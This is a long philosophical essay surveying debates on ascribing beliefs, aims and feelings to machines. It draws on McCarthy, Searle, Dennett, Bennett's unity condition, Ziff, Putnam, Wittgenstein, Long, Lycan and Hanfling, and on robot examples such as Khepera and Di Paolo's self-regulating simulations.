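Ascribing beliefs to machines is more clearly useful with larger systems. When the upstairs of McCarthy's house got too hot, he asked whether the upstairs thermostat wrongly believed it was cold there or the furnace thermostat wrongly believed the water was cold. Neither did; a stuck valve had kept a controller from shutting off the hot water. Similarly, a user whose program will not run on a shared computer may guess that the computer "thinks" the user's quota is exhausted, and can test that guess without knowing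 much about how the system works.

McCarthy thinks that describing a computer as having beliefs is useful even to someone with a complete listing of its program. The program's current state may be hard to observe, and a simulation might run a billion times too slowly. No finite number of simulations would establish a general statement about what the program does. He calls all his reasons epistemological, meaning that they come from limits on what we can find out. A critic can accept all of them as reasons to talk about a computer's beliefs and still regard the beliefs as a convenient fiction.

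Legitimacy, McCarthy's first standard, is harder to establish. If a person believes that the room is too cold, we expect them to put on a jumper, close a window or complain, and perhaps to change their mind if they hear that the thermometer is broken. We can expect a thermostat with that belief only to send a signal to the furnace. The two ascriptions express the same information only if we leave out most of what we would normally infer about the person. McCarthy would not accept that the thermostat must do all these other things, because he wants to ascribe mental qualities one at a time. But then his standard needs a rule for deciding which inferences matter, and he does not supply one.

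He gives criteria for judging a whole set of ascribed beliefs. The beliefs should be fairly consistent, change sensibly as information comes in, and lead to actions that serve the ascribed goals. We should also ascribe no more beliefs than we need, so we should ascribe none to a stone. Complexity alone does not justify ascribing beliefs, since a car is more complex than a thermostat but it is hard to find beliefs or goals to ascribe to it.

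In 1980, Searle criticised McCarthy's claim that thermostats can be said to have beliefs. He argued that a science of the mind has to begin by distinguishing things that have minds from things that do not, and that a theory on which thermostats have beliefs fails to make that distinction. Beliefs can be confident or hesitant, rational or superstitious, and he saw none of these qualities in a piece of metal on a wall. In his Chinese room example, a person who knows no Chinese follows rules for manipulating Chinese characters and produces intelligent replies. Searle concluded that following a program is not enough for understanding.

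McCarthy answers that Searle confuses the person with the process the person carries out. The process may understand Chinese although the person does not, just as a computer that executes only its machine language can run a program that interprets a different language. This is a reasonable reply about the Chinese room, but it does not answer Searle's objection to ascribing beliefs to a thermostat. He objected that the thermostat's states have too little in common with beliefs, whichever part or process we ascribe the beliefs to.

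### Patterns, and the charge of ascribing too much

Dennett defends the intentional stance as more than a convenience. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he imagines Martians who can predict every human movement from physics. They watch a stockbroker order shares and correctly predict his finger movements on the telephone and the vibrations of his vocal cords. But he could have acted on the same desire for the shares by placing the order with many other movements and sounds, with the same effect on the market. If the Martians do not see this, Dennett says, they have missed a real pattern.

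One objection to explaining behaviour by aims is that such explanations are too easy to find. We could say that a lectern wants to stay where it is and believes that keeping still will achieve this. Dennett replies that this description predicts nothing we could not already predict. By that standard the lectern does not warrant explanation by aims, but whether a thermostat does depends on how much added predictive power is enough.

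The philosopher Ned Block described a vending machine that normally sells a Coke for a dime. If someone puts in a nickel, it enters a second state in which another nickel buys the Coke, and Block treats that state as a low-level analogue of wanting a nickel. Bennett objects that the machine in this state just waits, rather than doing what it "thinks" will bring it a nickel. A thermostat, by contrast, does something that tends to produce the result it supposedly aims at, so it is a candidate for explanation by aims, even if that explanation turns out to be false.

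In *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* (May 2026), DeVita argues that interpretivism over-ascribes mental states to language models. Interpretivism is the view that a system has a belief if ascribing it makes sense of the system's behaviour and helps to predict it. By that standard, the chess computer Deep Blue knows how to play chess and the language model Claude wants to answer questions. DeVita accepts that such stories can be coherent and predictive, but denies that this makes them accurate. His simplest example is a robot vacuum that "wants" to look for dust.

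He is mainly concerned that words like "believes" will lead readers to infer the psychology of living things, when language models have a different architecture and different causes of behaviour. Anthropic uses the term "functional emotions" for internal representations of emotion concepts that influence a model's output. He criticises the term because there is no agreed theory of what emotions are. He also thinks it is not enough to speak of "quasi-beliefs", a term that leaves open whether the beliefs are real, because he finds the resulting explanations hollow.

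DeVita would describe the model's states as relations between information and output. In a K-state, his analogue of knowing, the model responds to a query by retrieving relevant items from its information base and producing a matching output. A B-state, the analogue of believing, adds a certainty between 0 and 1. In a D-state, the analogue of desiring, the model also ranks the possible outputs and returns the highest-ranked one.

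This would prevent some confusion, though the term "K-state" seems to apply to a library catalogue as well as to a language model. The D-state has a bigger problem, because DeVita says it ranks the options relative to some goal. If the goal is the user's, identifying the D-state does not show what the model's own goal is. If the goal is the model's, DeVita has reintroduced the notion he wanted to avoid. His warning about misleading words is sound, but it does not help determine which systems have goals.

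### Bennett's unity condition

Bennett thinks Dennett was right about patterns but needed a rule for when they justify explanation by beliefs and desires. He asks why we should ever prefer that kind of explanation if every movement of an animal also has a chemical one, and chemistry is more precise and applies more widely. He rejects the answer that some movements have no chemical explanation. A second answer is that we often do not know the chemistry, but he thinks it would be "a sad day for belief and desire" if that were the best we could do. McCarthy's reasons are mostly of this second kind.

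Bennett's own answer is the unity condition. A system's aims are genuine only if some class of its inputs and outputs meets two requirements:

- A single explanation by aims covers the class. There is one kind of goal, G, and on each occasion the system acted because it took what it was doing to be the way to get G.
- No single mechanistic generalisation covers the class.

The thermostat loosely meets the first requirement but fails the second. In Bennett's example, cooling to 66 degrees closes the switch and warming to 70 opens it. That rule covers everything the thermostat does without mentioning 68 degrees as a goal. Bennett concludes that the explanation by aims is false, though trying it may be instructive.

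A chameleon that catches a fly with its tongue seems a better candidate for explanation by aims, since it is natural to say that it wants the fly. But one fairly simple connection might control the tongue, with the fly's distance triggering it and the fly's position setting its direction. Bennett expects that thoughtful people would react with "Oh, so that's all it was!" if they learned this, and he takes this reaction as evidence for his condition.

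His positive case is an animal that gets food by running, climbing, digging, swimming or keeping still, depending on what it sees, smells and hears. A physiological description is unlikely to group these episodes together while leaving out behaviour unrelated to food. Seeing them as attempts to get food does group them, and it also supports predictions such as "It will go after that rabbit somehow", which a list of known mechanisms would not.

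Bennett distinguishes sensory kinds of input from evidential kinds. Inputs belong to one sensory kind if they share a feature of the stimulus itself, such as a particular chemical smell. The smell of a rabbit, a rustle in the grass and a fresh footprint share no such feature, but they can belong to one evidential kind because each can be evidence that there is a rabbit to catch. Outputs divide in a similar way. Contractions of the same muscles belong to one motor kind, while digging and climbing may have in common only that they are likely to lead to food. If a rule linking one sensory kind to one motor kind covers the behaviour, Bennett prefers that rule to an explanation by aims.

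How an input affects the animal matters, not how it looks to us. An animal may seem to recognise fear in others from many signs when it is really detecting one smell that frightened animals give off. An experimenter therefore has to test the signs separately. Bennett discusses an animal that makes the same movement whenever it meets a certain smell. The smell usually means a leopard is near, and the movement usually lets the animal escape. To find out whether it is avoiding leopards, an experimenter should give it evidence of a leopard without the smell, and arrange for some escapes to need a different movement. The experimenter should look at its behaviour after a few trials as well as its first response, since it may have to learn what the new signs mean.

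The condition allows for degrees. The case for explaining behaviour by aims is strong when thousands of mechanisms are involved and disappears when there is only one. Bennett calls such explanation "permissible but not very good" in many cases in between. He also presents the condition as necessary but not sufficient, so a system that meets it might still lack beliefs and desires for some other reason.

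### Objections to the condition

Donald Davidson took Bennett to mean that an animal could lose its beliefs because a scientist discovered how it worked. Bennett replied that what matters is whether there is a single mechanism, not whether anyone knows about it. If the chameleon has only one, it never had the aim, and the discovery corrects our mistake. This answers Davidson, but it means that we can be wrong about an animal whose behaviour we have explained successfully for years.

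Bennett thinks behaviour is good evidence of whether an animal's actions should be explained by its aims, even though we know little about nervous systems. When an animal responds to many different signs with many different movements, he finds it hardly credible that one mechanism is responsible.

The philosopher Christopher Peacocke objected that, on Bennett's view, the behaviour of a creature with only one way of catching flies could not be explained by its aims. Bennett replies that this depends on what "one way" means. If the creature makes one kind of movement in response to one kind of stimulus, he sees no strong intuition that it has thoughts about flies. If it makes one kind of movement in response to many different signs of a fly, it looks like a creature with an aim, but it also meets Bennett's condition for explanation by aims, because variety in the stimuli is enough. The reverse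 case, in which one unvarying stimulus leads to many different and always suitable movements, would be "magic", since the animal would have no way to detect which movement was needed.

Bennett's reply works against Peacocke's example as it stands. It is weaker against someone who thinks the chameleon may be hungry and see the fly as food, even if the route from eye to tongue is simple. The condition is about the number of links between inputs and outputs, and such a person thinks something else about the animal matters instead.

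A remark by McCarthy about thermostats raises a different difficulty. Thermostats measure temperature in many ways, so across all possible thermostats, the three beliefs are more constant than the mechanisms. The beliefs reveal a unity that no single mechanism explains, but it is a unity across machines, and Bennett's condition concerns the behaviour of one system. He could also say that the thermostats share only a function that their makers gave them. Still, the example shows that one has to say which cases a pattern should unite, as well as find the pattern.

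Bennett himself raises a further problem. In his example, Joe hates about forty cities, which happen to be all the cities he knows that have a ward system of government. He has a different reason for hating each one, and none of the reasons involves the ward system. It is true that Joe hates every city he knows with a ward system, but this does not explain why he hates Detroit or predict what he will think of the next such city he comes across. Likewise, an animal's many mechanisms for getting food might have come together by chance, and then "it wants food" would summarise the behaviour we had seen without explaining it.

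To rule this out, Bennett wants a reason why the animal has many mechanisms that get it food. Evolution could be the reason, since the mechanisms may have survived because they get food, and we can then expect others like them. Learning could be too, since an animal that wants food and learns from experience will probably pick up new ways of getting it. Bennett adds that a designer would do as well as evolution, provided the designer put the mechanisms in so that the creature would get food. On his account, then, the fact that someone else gave a machine its purpose does not prevent us from explaining its behaviour by that purpose.

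### One wiring rule and many routes

Suppose an engineer rewires Khepera, the small robot that recharged under a lamp, so that light on each side speeds up the opposite wheel. The robot turns towards the lamp and reaches the charger from almost anywhere in an open arena. Its paths vary, but one rule linking two light readings to two wheel speeds covers them all. Bennett treats inputs that differ only in the values of a few parameters as one kind, so this robot does not meet his condition, and neither does the thermostat.

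The engineer could add a switch that turns the wiring on only when the battery is low, so the robot ignores the lamp when charged. This looks more like wanting, but it barely helps the robot meet the unity condition. The switch is a toggle, as Bennett thinks blood sugar and sexual satiety are for an animal's mechanisms, and it does not give the robot a second way to find the charger.

The evolved Khepera is harder to classify. Its network takes in more than light, and Bennett does not say how many parameters are too many. Its origin does not count against explaining its behaviour by aims, since recharging helped networks survive the selection. But it seems to have depended on the lamp to find the charger, since it only circled without the lamp. It arguably belongs near the bottom of Bennett's scale.

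A more flexible robot might also find the charger by the hum of a transformer, by its remembered distance from a wall or by following another robot. It might drive round an obstacle, push it aside or wait for it to move. The cues that guide it to the charger have nothing in common as stimuli, and "It is trying to recharge" now groups behaviour that no single wiring rule covers.

An engineer might have produced all this by writing forty separate rules, each as simple as the thermostat's. This robot seems to meet Bennett's condition, because it has many mechanisms and the engineer included them so that it would recharge. Bennett accepts a similar result for animals, saying that creatures with many fixed instincts and no ability to learn could still have aims that explain what they do. Many people will think this too generous. The robot may cope with a new obstacle only because the engineer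 anticipated it. Bennett can reply that the condition is only necessary, but then it does not settle whether aims explain the robot's behaviour.

### Whether one program is one mechanism

One program can contain many mechanisms, so a computer-controlled robot does not automatically fail the condition. All forty rules might be in a single program, and Khepera's network does run one calculation over and over, but Bennett does not count mechanisms by counting objects. He says that two mechanisms can share most of their matter, and he would not treat everything an animal does as the work of one mechanism just because it has one brain.

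The full listing of the robot's program covers too much to replace an explanation by aims. A stricter critic could reply that the listing is itself one generalisation, since it covers every input and output without mentioning aims. But it includes bumping into walls, idling and sending error messages as well as trips to the charger, and it does not show what those trips have in common. The thermostat's 66-and-70 rule, by contrast, covers exactly the behaviour that we were tempted to explain by a goal.

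The same reasoning applies to language models. A model uses the same network to produce every piece of text, but this alone does not mean that one mechanism, in Bennett's sense, explains its behaviour. The test is whether a simple feature of the text, such as a recurring phrase, accounts for the behaviour that we want to explain by an aim. If the model works towards one result from differently worded information and by different steps, a rule about a phrase will not account for its behaviour.

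A machine could still achieve variety simply by storing a separate response for every situation in an enormous table. Each entry would count as a separate mechanism linking input to output. Prompted by Searle's Chinese room, Bennett offers a possible further requirement. If two responses serve the same goal, the inner routes leading to them should be more likely to overlap physically. The table would not meet this requirement, because its entries share only the lookup procedure, which serves every goal equally. Khepera shows at least a hint of this overlap in the unit whose activity rose as the robot went to recharge.

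## Arguments that psychological words apply only to living creatures

A robot with enough different ways of reaching its charger could meet Bennett's unity condition. The American philosopher Paul Ziff argued in 1959 that no amount of flexibility would give a robot feelings, because only living creatures can have them. Later, Long developed Ziff's idea into an argument about where a creature's aims come from. Many replies use stories about androids, robots that look and act like people.

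### "The robot feels tired"

Ziff held that "The robot feels tired" is a contradiction if meant literally, because "robot" means something that is not alive and English allows "feels tired" only of living creatures. Long (1994), in *Why Machines Can Neither Think nor Feel*, quotes Ziff's remark that "There could be a broken-down robot but not a dead one." Ziff treated other psychological words the same way, holding that a robot may calculate but cannot literally reason, and that it may voice an apology but cannot make one.

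The claim that psychological words apply only to living creatures is about what words mean, so building a better robot would not refute it. Okamoto (2018) makes this point in *"The Feeling of Robots" debate* against the idea that progress in robotics has settled the matter. Borderline cases of life, such as viruses, do not weaken the claim either, because the robots that philosophers argue about are clearly not alive.

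Ziff also argued from programming, writing that what a robot does "will depend on the whim of the man who makes it" and that an engineer could make one that acts tired after lifting a feather. When a man slumps into a chair after carrying a piano upstairs, we learn something about him, but when a robot slumps, we learn what its engineer wanted it to do. Ziff concluded that the only psychological truths here are about the people who make robots.

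The engineer's whim only partly explains why the robot slumps. It determines which robot the engineer builds, but the finished robot may go on slumping after heavy loads whatever the engineer later wants. If it slumped because its motors had overheated and needed to cool, we could learn something about the robot from the slump, though not that it felt anything.

J. J. C. Smart replied to Ziff within months in *Professor Ziff on robots* (1959). He suggested that if the Genesis story were literally true, Adam and Eve would be artefacts, but nobody would conclude that they had no feelings. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that having a maker rules out having a mind. Ziff could still say that Adam and Eve were alive and robots are not.

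In 1953 Michael Scriven defended much the same view as Ziff, but by 1960 he had changed his mind. He imagined a robot that could not lie and had learned about feelings from great literature. If it answered "Yes" when asked whether it had feelings, Scriven thought, we would have as much reason to believe that it understood the question as we have with other people. But a robot that cannot lie could still be mistaken. To rule out mistakes about its own feelings, the engineers would already need to know whether it had any.

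### Putnam's robot, Oscar

Putnam (1964), in *Robots*, imagined a robot, Oscar, whose internal states affect one another and its behaviour according to the same psychological laws that govern ours. An insult, for example, tends to put Oscar in a state that makes it aggressive unless it has strong reasons to hold back. Oscar may have electronic switches where we have neurons. Putnam asked whether such a robot would really be angry, or even conscious.

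One objection was that a robot plays back behaviour as a gramophone plays music, so when we laugh at its jokes we are enjoying the programmer's wit. Putnam thought this was true of a robot with a library of ready-made routines, but Oscar, the robot he imagined, has to be able to learn, because we can. It might start out as helpless as a newborn and pick up our culture from the people who raise it. If it then made up a joke, the programmer could take credit for a system that produces jokes, but not for the joke itself.

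Another objection was that a robot has no real character, since an engineer could reprogram it to behave in the opposite way. Putnam answered that surgeons might one day turn a criminal into a good citizen by operating on his brain. If the man could still learn and change afterwards, the surgeons would not have created a monster. Putnam added that we might conceivably discover that superintelligent creators had made us and foreseen everything we say, but that it would be absurd to infer from this that we had never been conscious.

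He gave more attention to an argument that Ziff had made to him in conversation. Suppose something grows in your garden and looks like a flower, but when you take it apart you find gears, vacuum tubes and tiny furnaces. You would call it a clever mechanism, not an unusual plant. Ziff inferred that structure, not behaviour, determines whether a thing is alive. On this argument, Oscar is not alive because it has the structure of a machine, and it cannot be conscious because only living things can be.

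Putnam accepted that Oscar could not be conscious without being alive, but he thought the flower was a misleading example. Plants do very little, so we naturally judge them by their structure. When something looks and acts like an animal, how its behaviour is organised matters more. He compared two androids with the same psychology and the same amount of programming, one made of soft, protoplasm-like material and the other of hardware. Ziff's account might require us to call the soft one alive and conscious and the hard one a mere machine. Putnam did not believe that the meaning of "alive" requires this.

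He also argued that a conscious robot is not a contradiction, because we can easily imagine a robot in love but cannot imagine a married bachelor. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because readers can also follow stories about time travellers who prevent their own births, and those stories may well be contradictory. Long makes a similar point about children who give thoughts to their toys, arguing that someone can pretend an inanimate thing is conscious without coherently conceiving of it as conscious.

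Putnam concluded that whether Oscar is conscious "calls for a decision and not for a discovery". We have to decide whether to treat robots as fellow members of our linguistic community, and until we do, "Oscar is conscious" is neither true nor false. He favoured accepting them, because he thought discriminating between hard and soft bodies was as silly as discriminating by skin colour. Rogers Albritton, who commented on the paper, thought Putnam "too ready to give robots the vote". He granted that we might helplessly accept a robot that talked incessantly, "whatever it amounts to".

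Albritton's qualification matters because, if Oscar can suffer, people who decide not to count its suffering have made a mistake about Oscar, not just a choice about language. Putnam would reply that this assumes a hidden fact about Oscar that its physical and psychological description leaves out. He imagined robots building their own robots and wondering whether these had sensations. He said that we, looking on, would see no reason to think there was a further property for them to find.

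### Wittgenstein's stone and fly

Ziff's claim that we can no more ascribe feelings to a robot than to a stone or a number echoes Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). In section 284, Wittgenstein tells us to look at a stone and imagine it having sensations, and says we might as well ascribe them to a number. When we look at a wriggling fly, he says, the difficulty vanishes and pain "seems able to get a foothold". He claims only that the idea of pain makes some sense here, not that the fly is in pain.

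In section 281, Wittgenstein says that we can say only of a living human being, and of what resembles or "behaves like" one, that it has sensations, sees, is blind, or is conscious or unconscious. In section 360, he considers the claim that a machine surely cannot think, and denies that it is an empirical statement. He adds that we say something thinks only if it is a human being or like one, although we also say it of dolls and ghosts.

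The philosopher Oswald Hanfling read section 281 as leaving room for robots. On his reading, whether psychological words apply to a machine depends on how closely its behaviour resembles ours, for example in engaging our sympathies. He could imagine artefacts that joined in all our talk of thought and sensation and expressed resentment if we called them machines. He thought we would need psychological words to deal with them, as we do with each other.

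Long thinks that such a machine might utter resentful words without expressing any resentment of its own. He and Hanfling disagree about what Wittgenstein meant by "behaves like". Hanfling takes it to refer to visible and audible performance, while Long takes it to refer to animate behaviour, which is what a living creature does purposively out of its own needs and interests. By Long's definition, no android behaves like a human being, however exact its performance. Long cites the *Blue Book*, where Wittgenstein compares "A machine thinks" to asking whether the number 3 has a colour. Long admits that such passages rely on intuitions that not all philosophers share, so quoting Wittgenstein does not settle the matter.

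Others have tried to supply the missing reason. John Cook read Wittgenstein as saying that sensations are states of living organisms, not private objects that could occur in any kind of body. Long likes this reading but notes that Cook assumes, without arguing for it, that whatever can express a sensation must be alive. Anita Avramides says that even a cleverly designed robot will sooner or later do something that changes our attitude to it. Long finds this disappointing because it does not apply to an android whose behaviour never reveals that it is a machine.

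Long's explanation of the fly starts from a toy beetle that runs on a watch battery and crawls realistically over the table. Once we know what it is, nothing in its movements makes the idea of pain seem applicable. Long infers that more than movement impresses us about the fly. We know that flies have a natural urge to move, find food and avoid capture, so we see this one as trying to get free. When a welding robot "tries" again and again to join two badly placed parts, the frustrated intentions are those of the people who run the production line.

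The comparison would be more convincing if the beetle and the fly differed only in that the fly is alive. The beetle is also much simpler, and a single mechanism presumably drives its legs whatever is happening around it. On Bennett's unity condition, that alone would explain why we do not think the beetle is trying to do anything. To tell whether the reason is its simplicity or its not being alive, we would need a mechanical beetle with a range of behaviour similar to a fly's.

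### Long's argument in premises

Long's defence of the view in *Why Life is Necessary for Mind* comes to this:

1. A psychological explanation of behaviour cites aims that arise from the subject's own needs, interests and concerns.
2. A robot that is not alive has no needs, interests or concerns of its own. It has only derived purposes, which it owes to its makers or users.
3. So no psychological explanation of a robot's behaviour is correct.
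4. Words such as "wants", "fears" and "believes" are literally true of something only if its behaviour calls for psychological explanation.
5. So these words are not literally true of robots.

Unlike Malcolm's argument from complete physical causes, this one gives no reason to doubt that people have purposes. It is consistent with a person's body being entirely mechanical, as long as the person is alive. Engineers can also use psychological words for a robot's states in some other sense without contradicting the argument.

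### Whether aims have to come from needs

Jay Rosenberg, in whose memory Long wrote the paper, gives some of the best support for the first premise, although he believed that rational machines were possible. He discussed ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning key words from what people typed into questions. A human therapist says things for reasons and wants to help the client, but ELIZA has no goals or interests. Rosenberg thought its real failing was that it did not and could not care, rather than that it did not understand.

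Rosenberg made the same point about animals. People were sceptical of Clever Hans, the horse that supposedly counted, because they could not see what a horse would do with arithmetic. The chimpanzees Sarah and Washoe were more persuasive because they communicated about things that mattered to them, such as tickling, bananas and car rides. Rosenberg concluded that we cannot identify what a creature is doing without knowing the point of the action, which depends on what the creature is and needs.

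Yet Rosenberg also wrote that being a person depends on the ability to speak, reason, deliberate and learn, and that what a thing is made of should matter no more than its colour or size. He called the opposite view "protoplasmic chauvinism". Long thinks these two lines of thought are in tension, because if intelligence requires caring about something, performing well is not enough for intelligence.

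Rosenberg answered that a computer might show that it had interests by acting on them, especially against ours, as HAL does in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Long cites Arthur C. Clarke's novel, in which HAL's designers built it to process information without concealing anything, then gave it knowledge of the mission that it had to keep from the crew. HAL broke down under the conflict. A machine that turns on its users may therefore be faulty rather than self-interested.

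Long says the same of an imaginary household robot called RUR, which becomes grumpy and refuses to serve drinks in the evening after a day of chores. RUR might resent its treatment, but a flaw in its program or code altered by cosmic radiation could also explain its behaviour. This reply is weaker than the one about HAL. Something in a servant's brain also changes when he begins to resent his employer, and Long accepts that a physical cause need not exclude a psychological explanation. Altered code would rule out resentment only if we already had reason to think that RUR could not resent anything.

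Another difficulty is that Long's first premise covers every psychological word, but it is more plausible for some than for others. William Lycan, one of Long's main critics, observes that philosophers who would grant beliefs to an android are often unwilling to grant it feelings. Clarke took a similar view of HAL, which could think by "any sensible definition of the word" but was free of the passions of organic life. It is easier to see why fear should require having something to lose than why believing that a door is shut should require it.

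The National Humanities Center's *Challenges for a Humanoid Robot* (2011) defends such a division for speech. It argues that words get their meanings from their place in a complex network that relates them to things, so a robot without sensations could mean what it said. If C3PO, the talking robot in *Star Wars*, warned us of something, we would act on the warning, and we would suffer badly if we treated its words as noise, yet Ziff would have to say that it had not literally warned anybody.

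It is disputed whether even emotions require feelings. Vaidya (2024), in *Can machines have emotions?*, rejects what he calls the naïve argument that machines cannot have emotions because they lack the capacity for feelings. He does not claim to have shown decisively that machines can have emotions. But if he is right, a robot's lack of feelings would not be enough to show that it has no emotions.

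### Whose purposes a robot has

The premise that robots have only derived purposes has drawn more criticism. Lycan grants that an android would have neither needs like ours nor natural origins, but he asks why the origin of a purpose should matter once the android has it. The android's experiences would also keep changing its program, so its activities would gradually depend less on what its makers put in. Physical defects, bugs and built-in randomness would give it quirks of its own.

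Long argues that an unpredictable robot is no more the author of its aims than a predictable one. He says of a machine that becomes less predictable with age, "Computers are like that." He compares an android to a Mars probe, which may choose the best way to examine a rock but examines rocks because they interest scientists.

Dennett argues that if having an outside source makes a machine's purposes derived, then human purposes are derived too. Engineers may give a robot high-level principles from which it works out its own strategies, so its intentions derive only indirectly from theirs. He thinks a human brain is also an artefact, which owes its purposes to natural selection, or "Mother Nature".

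Long dismisses talk of Mother Nature's intentions as an "anthropomorphic conceit", and he has a point. Natural selection has no intentions, so a rat looking for food can't be serving someone else's purpose, whereas a probe looking for rocks could be. But this shows only that someone else also has the purpose. Parents have their own reasons for teaching a child to fear traffic, but the fear is still the child's. Similarly, a sheepdog straining at the gate is acting on its own desire to herd, even though farmers bred it to have that desire.

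Long can reply that the child and the dog are alive, so they already have concerns of their own to which a new aim can be added. He should probably say this, but it changes his argument. The robot is now disqualified because it has nothing of its own at stake, rather than because somebody gave it its purposes. His best example also concerns what a machine has at stake. We could design an android to scream and run from a pit bull, and to behave differently when a technician carefully dismantles it for cleaning. Long asks how we would make the machine care about the difference if it cannot suffer or die.

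### Four thought experiments

Lycan and Hanfling devised cases to find out what our judgements depend on. All four subjects in them behave like human beings.

Lycan describes an android, Harry, that passes for an ordinary person and has the same range of behaviour as a talented American adult. He argues that we have the same evidence for Harry's experiences as for one another's, since we go by behaviour and not by what is inside. Anyone who denies that Harry is conscious has to show what defeats this evidence, and Lycan does not think that being non-living does. He also holds that every objection to experience in machines applies equally to experience in people.

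Long denies that the evidence is the same. He argues that an actor can reproduce a grieving man's behaviour without the grief, and he regards Harry as an amazing puppet with electronic strings. One objection is that this splits people into outward behaviour and a ghostly inner part that Harry lacks. Long replies that Harry's movements do not count as animate behaviour because Harry is the wrong kind of subject, not because it lacks an inner part.

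An actor playing a grieving man isn't grieving, but he does want to give a good performance, which is why we call it acting. Nobody inside Harry is pretending, so the comparison with an actor doesn't quite fit. The comparison with a puppet fits better if a programmer chose each of Harry's responses, and less well once Harry has learned its responses for itself. Long also mentions evidence that human sensations and emotions depend on chemicals that bind to receptors in cells, which might be hard to reproduce in a computer. That is a reason to doubt that anyone could build Harry's equal, but Long concedes that hardware might conceivably do what the chemicals do.

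**Hubert** is an imagined human being whom scientists assemble from billions of synthesised cells, as a molecular duplicate of an existing person. Lycan thinks that Hubert would surely have experiences, or at least that his unusual origin would not prevent them. Long agrees, provided that the cells form a growing, functioning organism and are not just stuck together like Lego. He also says that being artificial is not what rules out a mind in a robot. Scientists could presumably have chosen Hubert's temperament, so Long cannot hold that having a designer makes all of a subject's aims derived.

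In Lycan's thought experiment, a virus attacks the nervous system of an ordinary woman, Henrietta, and surgeons replace her neurons a few at a time with microchips that do the same work, until no living nerve tissue is left. Her intelligence, her talent for poetry and her reports of what she sees and feels stay the same. Lycan asks at which operation she is supposed to have lost her inner life. In 1999, researchers in San Diego took a small step in this direction by connecting an electronic neuron to fourteen living neurons from a spiny lobster, and it fell into rhythm with them.

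Long once held that psychological words would stop applying to Henrietta when she counted as brain dead. In the later paper he allows that, with an electronic brain in an otherwise organic body, she might still be a living organism with needs carried over from her earlier life. But if the surgeons also replaced the rest of her body, he argues, the result would be an android that voiced "outdated information" about a dead woman's feelings and could have no genuine interest in food, air, friends or relatives.

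Henrietta's desires for food and air could easily end, since the android needs neither. But her wish to see an old friend did not obviously depend on her digestion, and Long does not explain why it should end with her last living organ. Lycan's question about where to draw the line, however, proves little by itself, since some men are bald even though nobody can say which lost hair makes a man bald. Nor do Henrietta's reports settle whether she still has experiences, because chips that reproduced the work of her neurons would keep her talking in the same way even if she had none.

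Hanfling considers the case of Edward, an artificial person who has lived among us for years and has a steady job and the respect of his colleagues. One day Edward tells them what he is. Hanfling thinks they would not take back everything they had said about his feelings. Somebody who insisted that Edward felt nothing would be like a philosopher who claims to doubt that other people have minds but still treats them as if they do. In Hanfling's view, we cannot help treating some creatures as sentient; we do not do so because of evidence, and evidence about their origins or insides would not make us stop.

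Long suspects that Edward's colleagues would go on sympathising because they did not yet believe him. If he took himself apart in front of them, they might well change their minds. People do withdraw sympathy when they learn more. A passer-by who has pitied a beggar stops when he sees him laughing and counting his money round the corner. But the passer-by has seen further behaviour, which does not fit the beggar's distress. Edward's colleagues learn only what he is made of, and his behaviour has fitted his supposed feelings for years.

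| Case | Behaviour | Material | Origin | Alive? | Lycan or Hanfling | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry | Human | Electronic | Engineers | No | Has experiences, on the same evidence as people | No mind |
| Hubert | Human | Human cells | Scientists | Yes | Has experiences | Has a mind |
| Henrietta | Human, unchanged | Cells, then chips | Birth, then surgery | Disputed, then no | Still has experiences | Perhaps a mind while parts of her live, none afterwards |
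| Edward | Human, for years | Artificial | Manufacture | No | Sentient | No mind, once we are sure he is not alive |

Hubert is the most informative of the four, because he differs from us only in origin, and both sides agree that coming from a laboratory does not deprive a subject of a mind. Harry and Edward differ from us in material, origin and life at once, so a reader who thinks that Harry feels nothing cannot tell which difference is responsible.

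The cases also omit anything that is alive, or has needs as living things do, but is not made of cells. Long thinks it safe to assume that we would ascribe human states of mind to visitors from another planet who behaved very much like humans but whose biology was quite unlike ours. He would take this back if the visitors turned out to be devices built by alien engineers. He therefore requires life rather than human flesh, and he says we do not know whether life has to be based on carbon.

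A thought experiment also cannot show that a machine without needs would behave like Harry, because its author stipulates that it does. Our reactions to the story show how we are inclined to use words such as "feels", and the way the story is told can influence those reactions. Long points out that philosophers who believe in machine minds tend to give their androids names like Harry and Jane rather than serial numbers.

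### Machines that have to maintain themselves

Long considers a robot that recharges and lubricates itself and becomes aggressive if anyone gets in its way. He argues that its smooth running "is our concern, not its concern". That is reasonable for the Khepera robot, since a flat battery does it no harm. A rat's body, however, exists only because the rat keeps eating and rebuilding its own tissues, so it needs food whether or not anyone else wants it to eat.

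The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo asked in *Organismically-Inspired Robotics* (2003) whether a robot could come closer to having a stake in what it does. He drew on the philosopher Hans Jonas, who held that living things are concerned for their own existence because they must keep acting to survive. Di Paolo agreed with critics like Long that ordinary robots have no such stake, however well they perform. But he treated this lack as an engineering problem, not a consequence of what "robot" means.

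Di Paolo had already tried a modest version in simulation. In work published in 2000, he evolved robots with two light sensors to drive towards lamps, and also selected them for keeping each neuron's activity within a certain range. If a neuron left that range, its connections changed until it returned. When Di Paolo swapped the left and right sensors, the robots at first went the wrong way. In time, some began to approach the lamps again, although they had not been evolved to cope with the swap.

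The robots had no rule for dealing with swapped sensors. Steering the wrong way pushed the network's activity outside the range Di Paolo had chosen, and the network kept changing until the steering no longer did so. Long could object that Di Paolo set this range, and that a robot outside it does not break down as a starving rat does. Di Paolo did not claim that the robots had needs like an animal's, but he suggested that a robot might maintain a habit if the behaviour kept the network stable and the stable network preserved the behaviour.

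In Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), the biologist Tecumseh Fitch argues that living cells have "nano-intentionality", a capacity to respond to events by rearranging their own molecules. He describes this capacity as an observable, mechanistic result of evolution. Silicon computers lack it, so in his view the information they process means something only when people interpret it. If the capacity is mechanistic, though, engineers might one day build it into a machine made of other materials, and Fitch's argument would not apply to that machine.

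Self-maintenance is not enough for wanting, since a candle flame keeps itself going by melting and drawing up the wax it burns, and nobody thinks it wants wax. Di Paolo later added that a living system must also regulate itself, by detecting when it is nearing the limits of what it can survive and acting to stay within them. A machine that did this in many different ways, by finding power, avoiding damage and repairing its own worn parts, would meet Bennett's condition and would also have something at stake. Long could keep his thesis by calling the machine a new form of life, since he says that artificial life is compatible with the thesis. "It wants to recharge" might then be literally true of the machine, while "It feels tired" would still depend on whether running low on power felt like anything.

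## What happens to a word's meaning when it is used of a machine

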